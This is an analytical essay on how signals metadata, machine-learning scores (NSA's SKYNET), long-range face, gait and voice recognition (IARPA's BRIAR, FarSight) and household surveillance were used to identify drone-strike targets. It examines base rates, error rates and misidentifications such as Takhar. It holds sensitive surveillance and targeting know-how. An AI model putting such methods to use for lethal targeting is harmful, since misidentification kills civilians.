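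Zaidan's work would produce a score like this even if he was only a journalist. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, received his taped messages for broadcast, and spent years reporting on al-Qaida and the Taliban. A reporter who does that travels to many of the same places as a courier and has reason to be careful with his phone. In letters found in bin Laden's house, Zaidan appears as a journalist whom al-Qaida was comfortable dealing with. In one, bin Laden worries that someone might hide a tracking chip in Zaidan's belongings.

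The model may therefore have been right about how Zaidan's phone moved, but the data didn't show why he made the trips, which anyone considering a strike would have needed to know. An analyst looking for bin Laden had an obvious reason to take an interest in him, though journalists have good reason to object. The watchlist entry could also have made the score look stronger than it was. If officials had listed him because of the same trips and contacts, a reader who took the score as confirmation would have counted the same facts twice.

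No strike is publicly known to have been based on a SKYNET score. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing this program. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results.

Zaidan later sued, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Zaidan v. Trump*). He had inferred this from the slides, and the court made no finding that it was true. According to Midpage's case summary, *Zaidan v. Trump*, the court dismissed him from the case for lack of standing, meaning that he had not shown the kind of concrete injury that would allow him to sue. The case of his fellow plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist who had survived five aerial attacks in Syria, continued after Zaidan's dismissal, but an appeals court dismissed it too, according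 to Klehm (2021) in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*.

### How many flagged people would be couriers?

A false positive rate of 0.008 per cent sounds very low, but the model scanned a very large number of phones. Suppose that each of the 55 million selectors belongs to one person (in reality some people use several phones and others share one). The model would then flag about 4,400 innocent people:

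55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400

Nobody outside the agencies knows how many couriers there were. If there were 2,000, and the model found half of them, it would flag 1,000 couriers along with the 4,400 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person was a courier would be 1,000 / 5,400, or about 18.5 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of couriers among everyone searched:

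| Assumed number of couriers | Couriers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 4,400 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,400 | 69% |

At the earlier false positive rate of 0.18 per cent, the model would flag about 99,000 innocent people. If there were 2,000 couriers, only one in every hundred people flagged would be a courier.

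The score is still strong evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 50 / 0.008, so a courier is 6,250 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else. But if there are 2,000 couriers, the odds against any one phone user being a courier are about 27,500 to 1 before the score is considered, and 4.4 to 1 after he is flagged. To reach 95 per cent, the bottom of the intelligence agencies' "almost certain" band, analysts would need further evidence, independent of the score, that they would be about 84 times as likely to see if the man was a courier than if he was not. Drone footage of him driving to Peshawar would add little, because the score already reflects the trip.

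### Objections to the test

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train and test a model. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as adding that a test on the same records used in training would be worthless. According to the slides, the analysts removed each courier's phone from the training data before looking for it, which answers part of his objection. But the slides don't state whether the 100,000 random phones used in training were different from the 100,000 used in testing. If they were the same, the real false positive rate is higher than the reported one.

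Ball's complaint about the small number of couriers is harder to answer. Half of seven phones is three or four, so a single courier's score could change both the cut-off and the false positive rate. Some of the seven phones may also have belonged to the same person. If so, the analysts could have removed one of his phones from the training data and left another in, which would have made the test easier.

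The false alarms were also few, since 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is eight. With a count that small, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0035 to 0.016 per cent, or from 1,900 to 8,700 innocent people flagged. The analysts treated every random phone as innocent, which may have made the model look worse than it was. If Pakistan had 2,000 couriers, a random 100,000 phones would include about four of theirs. The model should have caught two of those, so two of the eight false alarms might have been real couriers.

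The analysts added only those phones from NSA reports that had "interesting" travel patterns, then trained the model to recognise travel patterns. This may have made the model better at finding people who matched the analysts' existing idea of a courier. After these phones were added, the model did slightly worse on the slides' other measure, how high it ranked the known couriers.

The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. The analysts believed this showed they were "on the right track", because they calculated that a random 500 would include fewer than one monitored phone. But that calculation implies that the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million phones, far more than any plausible number of couriers for al-Qaida's leaders. The overlap suggests that the model could find phones that interested the NSA, a much broader group than couriers. The top hits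 included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist".

Defenders of the program reply that a score like this only starts an inquiry. Gerwitz (2016) complained in *Bureaucratic Agency* that press coverage would lead most readers to conclude that flawed algorithms were directing "killer robots", and welcomed a calmer account that described the approach as fairly normal for sifting data. The results are labelled preliminary in the slides. An agency looking for al-Qaida's leaders also had good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him.

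This is a good defence of SKYNET as a search tool. If one lead in five was sound, that would be a very good result from a search of 55 million phones. But treating the names as leads protects the people on the list only if everyone who later handles a name knows that the original lead had a one-in-five chance of being sound. After several offices have summarised the file, a person on the list may appear only as a suspected courier. In Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, scores played a much more direct part in the decision to strike.

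Designers also can't improve a search tool unless they learn of its mistakes. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015), a post on a national security blog, argues that the NSA would rarely learn of them because the United States often did not find out whom its drones had killed. The post offers no direct evidence about what the NSA did with strike results, but records from Afghanistan support its claim that the dead often went unidentified.

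### Operation Haymaker

In late 2011 and early 2012 the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the most secretive US special forces, began hunting members of al-Qaida and the Taliban in Kunar and Nuristan, two mountainous provinces in north-eastern Afghanistan. The campaign was called Operation Haymaker. Several helicopters had crashed there on earlier raids, so commanders turned to drones, according to Morgan's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle*. A source in the intelligence community leaked records of the campaign to The Intercept, which published them in October 2015 as part of the Drone Papers.

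The collection also describes how military staff condensed a target's file into a one-page "baseball card" for senior officials. The Intercept describes the card as a way to display data, map a person's relationships and identify his pattern of life. In Yemen and Somalia, once the president had approved the target on the card, JSOC had 60 days to strike. The Intercept reports that JSOC also needed near certainty that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them. If the 60 days ran out, analysts had to build the case again, which could encourage a strike before the permission expired.

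A Haymaker request for permission to kill Qari Munib, dated 30 October 2012, shows what an approver might see. It described Munib as a Taliban subcommander responsible for attacks on coalition and Afghan forces. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* lists the request's conditions for the strike: signals intelligence that matched the target, continuous video, visual identification within 24 hours of the strike, and a low probability of collateral damage. A bar in one corner of the request, labelled "Confidence Level" and numbered from one to ten, had a marker between nine and ten.

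Those conditions required more than a phone signal, but the bar did not separate the probability that the man was Munib from the quality of the evidence. It also did not show an approver which part of the identification was weakest.

Within a week, a drone was filming a compound where Munib was known to sleep and where analysts had picked up a signal linked to him. The video showed five men of military age. Analysts matched the signal to one of them, who wore a robe and a white cap, and the drone killed him. The military's summary recorded one enemy killed, with confirmation that he was Munib still pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. The public record does not show whether this was a misleading account of the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else.

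### The phone and its owner

According to The Intercept, "touchdown" was military slang for a strike that neutralised the target's phone, and "jackpot" for one that killed the intended person. The Intercept claims that most drone strikes were aimed at phones, and that a phone could become "a deadly proxy" for its owner.

Morgan describes a more careful practice in Haymaker. The team located the target through tips from informants or electronic surveillance, then aircraft tracked his phone while drones kept him on camera. The cameras could not show a face, but the newest could show a limp, the colour of a vest, or whether someone was holding a phone. If the target went into a building or under trees, the team might have to start again.

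Continuous video helps analysts confirm that they are still watching the same man, but it cannot correct an error about whose phone he is carrying. If there is only a 70 per cent chance that the phone is still Munib's, perfect tracking of the man carrying it leaves a 70 per cent chance that he is Munib. An approver who hears that signals and video agree may not realise that both can depend on the same assumption about whose phone it is.

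### A SIM card in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, before Haymaker began, American forces attacked an election campaign party in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. They believed they were killing Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor there. Villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believe the strike killed ten civilians, including Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's agent, according to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*.

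emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) summarises how the error began. Information from a detainee led analysts to identify Amin, who was the detainee's relative, and they monitored the phones around him. They then came to believe that Amin had started using a SIM card that was in fact Amanullah's. From then on, better tracking only led them more reliably to Amanullah.

For *The Takhar attack* (2011), Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers in the unit responsible. She concludes that the unit killed the wrong man. Amanullah had once been a Taliban commander but had laid down his arms in 2001. Amin was still alive, and an interviewer later spoke to him in Pakistan. The military still maintained that the two were one person. One Special Forces officer told Clark that the unit had been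 following telephones, not names.

Clark blames the reliance on phone monitoring with almost no human intelligence to check it. A simple check would have been enough, since Amanullah was campaigning openly. Senior Afghan officials could not believe that anyone had mistaken him for a Taliban commander.

### Contact as evidence

Analysts often judge people by those they call or meet. Munib's file included a chart linking him to six other people. Such a chart can show that people are connected, but the connection may be through family, business, politics or war. If a commander's phone is in contact with 40 others and ten of them belong to fighters, someone identified only by that contact has a 75 per cent chance of not being a fighter.

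One of the six, a timber trader called Haji Matin, had become an insurgent after a business rival falsely denounced him to the Americans. US forces bombed his home and killed several members of his family, according to The Intercept. Matin may well have belonged on the chart by the time analysts drew it, but the original tip was false. Although human sources can correct errors in phone data, they can also introduce new ones.

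Analysts can also treat physical closeness to a target as evidence. The source of the Haymaker documents said that JSOC would go ahead with a strike when intelligence suggested that the target "may be in that group of men", which he regarded as a leap of faith. Clark raises the legal question of whether the military had come to treat people as combatants solely because they were near a listed target.

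### The Haymaker figures

The documents count intended targets and deaths over two overlapping periods:

| Period | People killed in airstrikes | Intended targets killed | Share of the dead who were not intended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months of 2012, through the summer | 155 | 19 | 88–89% |
| January 2012 to February 2013 | 219 | 35 | 84–86% |

The percentages are ranges because it is unclear from the five-month table whether the number killed includes the intended targets, and the same doubt may apply to the longer period. The Intercept also gives the 35 as a minimum in one passage and a maximum in another. These uncertainties barely change the result, since in both periods more than four in five of the people killed were not the intended targets.

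That does not mean that four in five were civilians, or that analysts had misidentified them. The source said they were not all necessarily innocent, Fortune (2015) reports, and some were probably fighters accompanying a commander. The military recorded the dead as "enemies killed in action", but this label does not show how many were fighters. The source said that the military applied it to unidentified men unless evidence proved that they were not combatants. The law of war requires militaries to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. This account comes from one anonymous person, and US special operations headquarters in Afghanistan declined to comment on the campaign.

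The number of strikes gives a better idea of how often identification worked. In the five months, 27 airstrikes killed 19 intended targets, which the military presented as a 70 per cent success rate. Each mission sought one person, so about eight strikes did not produce a confirmed kill of the intended target. Those targets may have escaped, died without confirmation, or never been there. Even the 19 deaths are not certain, because confirming a death could take days of monitoring communications and questioning informants.

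A special operations officer defended the campaign to Morgan by saying that when drones can follow men for miles along trails, "you're not going to kill anyone else". That was presumably true of some strikes, but it cannot be true of the whole campaign, because 27 strikes killed 155 people, an average of nearly six per strike. Over the same five months, 27 ground raids captured 61 people, 13 of them intended targets, and reportedly killed two. Raids put American troops at much greater risk, but they let soldiers identify the people they capture.

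### What to ask about the phone

A report that "the target's phone is in the compound" gives an approver only the location of a device. The recommendation should also state who was last confirmed to be using the phone, when, and which independent source confirmed it.

The date matters because people lend phones and pass on SIM cards. SKYNET's analysts took frequent changes of SIM card or handset as a sign of a courier, so phones were least reliable for identifying the people they most wanted to find. In Takhar, the crucial question was who had confirmed that Amin was using the new SIM card after the supposed change.

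A source is independent only if its identification does not rely on the phone. Video of a man at the phone's location is not independent unless something else in the video identifies him. A better source would be someone who knows the target and has recently seen him using the phone, provided the approver also learns whether that person has a grudge or something to gain. A voice match during a call could also connect the target to the phone, if analysts have a reliable recording of his voice for comparison.

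If nobody has recently confirmed who is using the phone, the staff should tell the approver that the link between the man and the phone is an assumption, and how long it would take to check.

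## Recognising faces and voices at long range: the BRIAR programme

Tracking a phone shows where it is, but not who is holding it. Software could identify that person without relying on the phone's history, by comparing a face on the drone's video or a voice on an intercepted call with a sample on file. Face recognition works very well on a passenger looking into a camera at an airport gate, but much less well on a man filmed from a distance and from above.

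### From two images to a match

A face matcher uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers. The network has learned from a very large number of pictures to produce similar lists for images of the same person. The software then measures how close two lists are and gives a similarity score. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FarSight, which represents a face with 512 numbers and adds one more for the quality of the image.

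FarSight's match score can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. In the examples that Liu and colleagues publish, the software accepts a match at 0.79 in one task and at 1.16 in another. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the software declares a match. Lowering it catches more true matches but also lets in more false ones.

An invented example in Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, shows how much can depend on this choice. The three work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests recognition software. A woman called Marcia appears throughout one video, but the software keeps losing track of her and so searches its files for her three times:

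| Search | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mary, 3.142 | Maria, 2.998 | Marcia, 1.626 |
| Second | Mary, 2.901 | Marcia, 2.798 | Mei, 1.616 |
| Third | Marcia, 4.498 | Mei, 1.616 | Mae, 0.750 |

With a threshold of 4, only the third search produces a match, and it is correct. With a threshold of 3, the first search also produces a match, but to Mary. Someone who heard only that the software had matched Mary would not know that Maria had scored almost as high.

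The right threshold depends on the use. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) notes that applications differ in how many false positives they can tolerate, whether a person reviews the results, how likely the person sought is to be in the files, and how serious a mistake would be. An agency looking for leads can accept a low threshold and sort through the results, but the same threshold would be reckless for confirming the target of a strike.

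### One file or a thousand

Verification compares an image with the file of one named person, while a search compares it with everyone in a gallery, which may not include the person in the image. Each extra file is another chance of a false match. If a matcher wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, and its errors are independent, then comparing a man with 1,000 strangers produces at least one false match about 63 per cent of the time. A search therefore needs a higher threshold than verification, so it misses more of the people it should find.

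A strike on a named man usually calls for verification, in which analysts check whether the man in the courtyard is him. But if software first picked him out by searching a large gallery, the match is only as reliable as a search result. A decision-maker may not realise this if the recommendation gives just one name and one score.

### What BRIAR set out to do

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for American intelligence agencies. Its Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range programme, or BRIAR, began in November 2021 and was due to last four years. According to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), the aim was to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers or drones looking down at an angle of at least 20 degrees.

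Nextgov's *Intel Agencies Seek to Perfect Biometric Recognition from Drones* (2020) reported that earlier federal projects had found face recognition depended heavily on lighting and camera position, which nobody can control at long range. BRIAR therefore combined the face with body shape and gait (how a person walks). According to slides by Liu, seven full teams and two partial ones took part in the first phase, and two teams reached the last. One was the Michigan State University team that leads work on FarSight.

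The programme filmed volunteers at distances of up to 1,000 metres, and from drones at heights of up to 400 metres. The volunteers changed clothes between recordings so that the software could not rely on clothing to recognise them. In the main test, FarSight had to recognise 424 people in video shot from far away or from above. Each of the test's two galleries held about 880 people, with an average of around 90 photographs and 12 videos per person.

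Liu and colleagues report these results, which are the developers' own measurements:

| Task | What counts as success | Face visible | Face unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Accepting the right person, with the threshold set to accept 0.1% of wrong pairs | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Search, person known to be in the gallery | Ranking the right person among the top 20 | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Search, person may not be in the gallery | Finding the right person, with the threshold set so that 1% of people outside the gallery trigger a false match | 55.1% | 30.7% |

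A briefer could truthfully describe the same software as 96, 83 or 55 per cent accurate. The 96 per cent figure is the least useful for a strike, because it refers to a list of 20 candidates, at least 19 of whom are the wrong person. When the face was unusable, gait contributed most to recognition, and gait alone was enough to verify 61.2 per cent of people.

An earlier version of FarSight did much worse on the same test, verifying 48.7 per cent of people with visible faces and finding 20.8 per cent in the harder search.

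NIST has also tested FarSight on BRIAR video, using a gallery with better pictures and one frontal photograph per person. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32 per cent of the people it should have found, with false alarms at 1 per cent. The other BRIAR finalist missed 54 per cent, and two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent.

Results at close range are far better. In a 2018 evaluation, NIST found that the best software could search good portraits of 12 million people with an error rate below 0.2 per cent. By 2024 the best software in NIST's video tests missed almost nobody at an airport boarding gate, even with a gallery of 48,000. FarSight missed 32 per cent with a gallery that averaged only about 560 people, though the comparison is rough because the tests set their thresholds differently.

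### From the test range to a drone

Hom and colleagues report that software could recognise cooperative people filmed through a long lens at 300 metres, even in heavy turbulence, but that accuracy fell sharply from 650 metres. Military drones often fly much higher. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical account of drone warfare based on sources from around 2015, says that identifying an individual from a Predator drone at 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres, three times BRIAR's longest range) is essentially impossible. CorpWatch also claims that only the newest drone cameras came close to the image quality needed to tell men from women.

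A better lens can capture more detail of a distant face, so distance alone does not determine whether a system can recognise it. Cameras have improved since then, and classified systems may outperform anything in the published tests. BRIAR's cameras looked down at up to 50 degrees, so CorpWatch's further claim that face recognition requires a camera at eye level no longer holds. But a result from 400 metres up does not establish the error rate at 3,000 metres. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the research, still describes identifying people from aerial footage as very challenging, even for human viewers.

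The people in view may also differ from the volunteers. Long robes hide the legs, so an error rate measured on people in trousers may be wrong for a man in robes like those Qari Munib was wearing when a drone killed him. A wanted man may deliberately cover his face or change his walk, and NIST did not include detecting evasion in its video tests. His file may hold one old photograph instead of 90 recent ones.

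Processing the video can introduce errors. Liu and colleagues show a case in which three people cross paths and standard tracking software attaches one person's label to another. Without the correction they added, the software could analyse the right man's face and someone else's walk. They also warn that sharpening a blurred image can add false features that change who the person appears to be. Their own sharpening method, designed to avoid this, raised face verification only from 62.9 to 64.1 per cent. An approver may therefore overestimate how much a clearer picture improves the match.

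The public record shows more about what the government wanted from this research than about how anyone has used it. IARPA lists counterterrorism among the missions BRIAR should support, and ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022) names the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department as BRIAR's intended users. Years earlier, the US Army gave Progeny Systems a contract for drones that could remember faces and pick targets out of crowds. Popular Science's *Army Developing Drones That Can Recognize Your Face From a Distance* describes the company's claims for the system but no combat test.

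None of this shows that a face or gait match has ever supported a drone strike. IARPA's summary does not mention strikes, but that proves little because agencies would probably keep such use secret.

### Voices on a bad line

Speaker recognition works in much the same way, but compares two samples of speech instead of two images. NIST has evaluated the technology since 1996, and recent evaluations include many of the difficulties an intelligence agency would face.

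*The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) included comparisons in which the reference sample and the new sample were in different languages, and others in which one came from a telephone call and the other from the soundtrack of a video. An agency might face both differences if its only reference recording of a militant was a propaganda video in Arabic and it had to compare that with an intercepted call in Pashto. The software has to distinguish the characteristics of the voice from the effects of the language, the microphone and the phone line.

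NIST kept both kinds of comparison in its 2024 evaluation, which also used noisy telephone conversations. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025) describes one team's entry. The team designed part of its software to account for uncertainty in its own estimates, because this had consistently improved results on earlier NIST data.

Militants who fear interception may speak for only a few seconds, which also makes them harder to recognise by voice. *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Lee, Greenberg and Godard, 2023) tested a related task, identifying which language someone is speaking, on samples containing between 3 and 35 seconds of speech. Longer samples improved accuracy considerably up to a point, after which the gains became small. The figures do not carry over to recognising a speaker, but a very short sample gives any such system less to work with.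 An error rate measured on full conversations could therefore make a match on a brief greeting look more reliable than it is.

A correct voice match identifies only the person speaking. If five men are in a courtyard, staff still need to show which of them was on the phone and that he has stayed in view since. Listening to a call can establish much less than a speaker match. Israeli officers checking targets from the Lavender system reportedly listened only to tell whether the speaker was a man.

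### Adding a voice to a face

How much a match raises the probability that the man is the target depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the software is to accept the right person as a wrong one. In the verification test with visible faces, FarSight accepted the right person 83.1 per cent of the time and a stranger 0.1 per cent of the time, a ratio of 831. If poor light and a family resemblance raised the false match rate to 4 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 20, even if the software recognised the right man just as often.

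Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the man in view is the target, which is odds of 1 to 9. A face match with a ratio of 20 multiplies the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 20 / 29, or 69 per cent. An independent voice match with a ratio of 10 multiplies them again to 200 to 9, or 96 per cent, which just reaches the intelligence agencies' "almost certain" band. As with SKYNET, the starting point matters. From 1 per cent, the same two matches would reach only 67 per cent.

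Multiplying the ratios is valid only if a mistake in one match does not make a mistake in the other more likely. The target's brother, for example, may both look and sound like him. Suppose the voice matcher accepts 80 per cent of true pairs and 8 per cent of strangers, which gives the ratio of 10, but accepts 40 per cent of brothers. If the man must be either the target or his brother, the voice match has a ratio of only 2, and it raises the probability that he is the target from 69 to 82 per cent instead of 96.

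FarSight's face, gait and body scores overlap in a similar way, since all three can come from one clip. The system combines them into a single score, giving more weight to whichever is clearest. A recommendation that lists the combined match and adds the gait match as further support counts the gait twice.

An error in the reference file is worse, because it can make every later match misleading. In Takhar, American forces attributed Zabet Amanullah's SIM card to the Taliban official Muhammad Amin. If analysts had recorded calls on that card and filed the voice as Amin's, even accurate software would have matched every later call by Amanullah to Amin. A photograph of Amanullah in the same file would have produced a face match as well. The face match would not have been further evidence that he was Amin, because both matches would have shown only that he was the man in the file.

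As with Munib's phone, a perfect match cannot correct a mistake about whose samples are in the file. Staff can find such a mistake only by checking the file, for instance by showing the photograph to someone who knows the target and has not seen the label.

### What should come with a match

A recommendation that cites a match should give the software's error rates for video taken from a similar height, angle and distance, or for speech of similar length and noise. If nobody has tested the software under such conditions, the staff should tell the approver that the error rate is unknown. They should also say how many clips they tried, because at a false match rate of 1 per cent, ten independent attempts on the wrong man have nearly a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one match.

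The approver also needs to know where the reference sample came from, who confirmed that it shows the target, how good it is and how old it is. Age matters even for good portraits. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, at least 10 per cent of images were so old or poor that true matches could not be distinguished from false ones by their scores, and a person had to judge them.

The next-best candidates show whether the match stands out. A search produces them automatically, but because verification compares the image only with the target, staff can also compare it with his brothers and other men known to use the house. Lookalikes are a recognised problem in this technology, and a score of 4.5 means much less if a cousin scores 4.3.

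NIST researchers have also considered what the software itself should provide. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its output
- make the explanation understandable to the person using it
- make sure the explanation reflects how it actually produced the output
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer

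They call the last of these "knowledge limits". Their example is a system for classifying birds. If the picture is too blurred, it should report that it has found a bird but cannot identify the species. Similarly, a system analysing a drone feed would report that there is a man in the courtyard but the image is too poor to identify him.

In an earlier paper, *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) apply the principles to faces and voices. They argue that software designed for frontal faces should refuse to compare two faces seen from the side and should alert its operators. For voices, they suggest that the system give no decision within a certain range of scores or under certain conditions, such as when there is too little speech or the person is shouting or crying. They add that the explanation people need depends on how much time they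 have and what they will do with the result. A police officer deciding whether to question a suspect needs much less detail than a jury. The person approving a strike may have as little time as the officer, so the staff need to test the system and check the file before the man appears on the screen.

A system that strictly rejects poor images will often give no result when a commander most wants help, and the target may leave in the meantime. But a forced answer from an unusable image adds no information, and the approver may treat it as evidence.

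The approver must also be able to tell "no decision" from "no match". An unusable image gives no decision, and the chance that the man is the target stays at 10 per cent. If the image is good enough but the software finds no match, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent at FarSight's verification rates for visible faces. A recommendation that mentions only successful matches would leave out this evidence that he is not the target.

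## Family and routine as evidence: the strike on Ayman al-Zawahiri

The people a man lives with can help identify him when no camera has a clear view of his face. In 2022 the CIA used this kind of evidence to find Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had led al-Qaida since American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. He was living with relatives in Kabul. At 6:18 a.m. on 31 July, a drone fired two missiles at him on his balcony.

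The fullest account comes from the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), held shortly before President Joe Biden announced al-Zawahiri's death. The official spoke anonymously and had a strong incentive to present the decision as careful. The government has not published the underlying intelligence, so outsiders can examine only the reasoning the official described.

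### A household, then a man

American agencies had known for several years of a network they believed supported al-Zawahiri. After US troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, the CIA studied it more closely because some officials expected al-Qaida's leaders to return, according to *How the CIA tracked the leader of al-Qaida*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

In 2022 the agencies found that al-Zawahiri's wife, his daughter and her children had moved into a house in Sherpur, a wealthy part of Kabul. The house belonged to an aide to senior figures in the Haqqani network, a powerful wing of the Taliban. BBC's *Ayman al-Zawahiri* reports that the agencies noted the distinctive mannerisms of a woman they identified as his wife, and her precautions against leading anyone to him.

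They then concentrated on an older man who, as far as they could tell, never went out. Harris (2022) reports in the Washington Post that he would step onto the third-floor balcony soon after daybreak, sometimes to read and always alone. When intelligence officials told the White House about the house on 1 April, they already believed that al-Zawahiri was there, and they became more confident over the following months. A separate team of analysts reviewed all the data on the occupants and, the White House official said, eliminated every reasonable candidate except al-Zawahiri.

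### Why relatives are strong evidence

A search that begins with a man's family has far fewer candidates than SKYNET's search of 55 million phones. Many men in Kabul were about al-Zawahiri's age, but very few would have lived with his wife, daughter and grandchildren.

The family also led analysts to a specific building. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the CIA had been confident in 2012 and 2013 that it had found al-Zawahiri's village in Pakistan, but it could not strike because it never worked out which of about a dozen compounds was his.

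Invented figures can show how the household and the routine combine as evidence. Suppose analysts are sure the family is al-Zawahiri's and, before watching the house, put the chance that the older man is al-Zawahiri at 40 per cent. Suppose also that al-Zawahiri would be 90 per cent likely to stay indoors for months, and anyone else who might live there 10 per cent likely. Seeing that the man never leaves multiplies the odds that he is al-Zawahiri by nine, from 4 to 6 to 36 to 6, a probability of about 86 per cent. If a man picked at random from the city had the same habit, the chance that he was al-Zawahiri would still be very low, because it would start so much lower.

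But the result depends on having the right family. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that the women and children are someone else's relatives, the 86 per cent falls to about 77. Harris wrote two days after the strike that the other occupants were "now believed to be" al-Zawahiri's family, which suggests that their identity was also a judgement. The reasoning could also be circular. Analysts might recognise the women partly because they seem to be hiding al-Zawahiri, and then recognise al-Zawahiri because he lives with the women. To avoid this, they need evidence about the family that is independent of the man, perhaps from the support network. The public accounts do not show how much of this evidence they had.

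### Who else he could have been

RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, noted that rumours of al-Zawahiri's death had circulated several times in recent years and that he had reportedly long been in poor health. If he had died, his widow might well have moved to Kabul under Haqqani protection and shared the house with an elderly brother or in-law, who might never have gone out if he was infirm. The Haqqanis might also have housed another al-Qaida fugitive with the family, and he would not have gone out either.

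The family's precautions suggest that they were al-Zawahiri's relatives, but are only weak evidence that he was upstairs. The relatives of one of the world's most wanted men would have reason to avoid being followed even if he lived in another city or was dead.

Other evidence could have helped more. The White House official said the United States had a video from that year in which al-Zawahiri called for attacks on Americans. If analysts had dated it correctly, he was alive that year. The official also said al-Zawahiri kept making videos in the house, which would place him there, but did not explain how anyone knew this. Analysts had "identified" him on the balcony many times and for sustained periods, but the official would not describe the sources, so the public does not know whether someone recognised his face, matched his voice or had an informant.

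Identifying someone by elimination works only if the right person is on the list of candidates. Fresh analysts may think of a candidate whom the first team missed, and they have less invested in the original theory. But the fresh analysts in this case were reviewing the same data, so they would probably have inherited any mistake in it. The CIA had learned the danger of false information in 2009, when Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, offered to lead it to al-Zawahiri. His information about al-Zawahiri's health convinced American officials that he was genuine, but he was a double agent, and he killed seven CIA officers with a suicide bomb at their base in Khost. Officials said that the Kabul identification drew on "multiple, independent sources", which is the right protection against a double agent, provided that none of the sources got its information from another.

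### The family within reach of the missile

The evidence that identified al-Zawahiri also showed that children lived in the house. The surer analysts became that he was with his daughter's family, the surer they had to be that an attack on the building would endanger that family. Phone evidence has less of this drawback, since a man may carry his phone well away from home. The problem is worst when forces wait for a man to join his family before they attack, as Israeli forces reportedly did in Gaza with the "Where's Daddy?" alert system.

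In Kabul, planners could strike al-Zawahiri on the balcony, away from the relatives whose presence had helped to identify him. A large explosive could have damaged the closely spaced houses nearby, and officials considered a special forces raid far too dangerous, so they chose a version of the Hellfire missile designed to kill one person.

The separation made al-Zawahiri harder to identify, because Taliban leaders sometimes met at the house and an older man on the balcony might be a visitor. The drone's operators had to recognise the man analysts had been watching rather than rely on the address.

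They also had to predict that nobody would join him. If a grandchild came out with him on a share *q* of mornings, and one morning did not affect the next, the chance of seeing him alone on *n* mornings in a row would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Analysts could learn very little from three solitary mornings, which would happen 5 per cent of the time even if a grandchild joined him on 63 per cent of mornings. Sixty solitary mornings would be about as unlikely if a grandchild joined him on 5 per cent of mornings. The government has not said how many mornings it watched. Live video could show whether someone else was on the balcony, but probably not whether a child was just inside the door.

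A reporter asked the White House official whether Biden would have accepted some deaths in al-Zawahiri's family. The official did not answer directly, saying only that there had been no reason to expect any. Biden reportedly approved the strike on the condition that it minimise the risk to civilians "to the greatest extent possible". On its face, that is looser than requiring near certainty that no civilian will be hurt, because the lowest achievable risk may still be high.

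### Biden's questions

On 1 July intelligence officials brought a scale model of the house to the White House Situation Room. The CIA had built it with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and images, according to CIA's *Zawahiri Safehouse Model*. Biden questioned his advisers there and again on 25 July. Liptak (2022), in *Biden examined scale model of Zawahiri's home*, reports that he asked how the sun might light the house. Officials did not always give his reasons, but each question would have helped to settle a particular doubt:

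| What Biden reportedly asked about | Doubt it addressed |
|---|---|
| How officers had found al-Zawahiri and confirmed their information | Whether this was the right man, or the case rested on a weak source |
| The model, the building plans and the construction materials | Whether the house might collapse on the people inside |
| Light and weather | Whether conditions could spoil the strike or endanger civilians |
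| The rooms behind the third-floor door and windows | Whether someone out of sight might be close to the balcony |
| Other ways to reduce civilian harm | Whether a safer plan existed |
| The effect of al-Zawahiri's death on al-Qaida and the region | Whether killing him would achieve enough to justify the risks |
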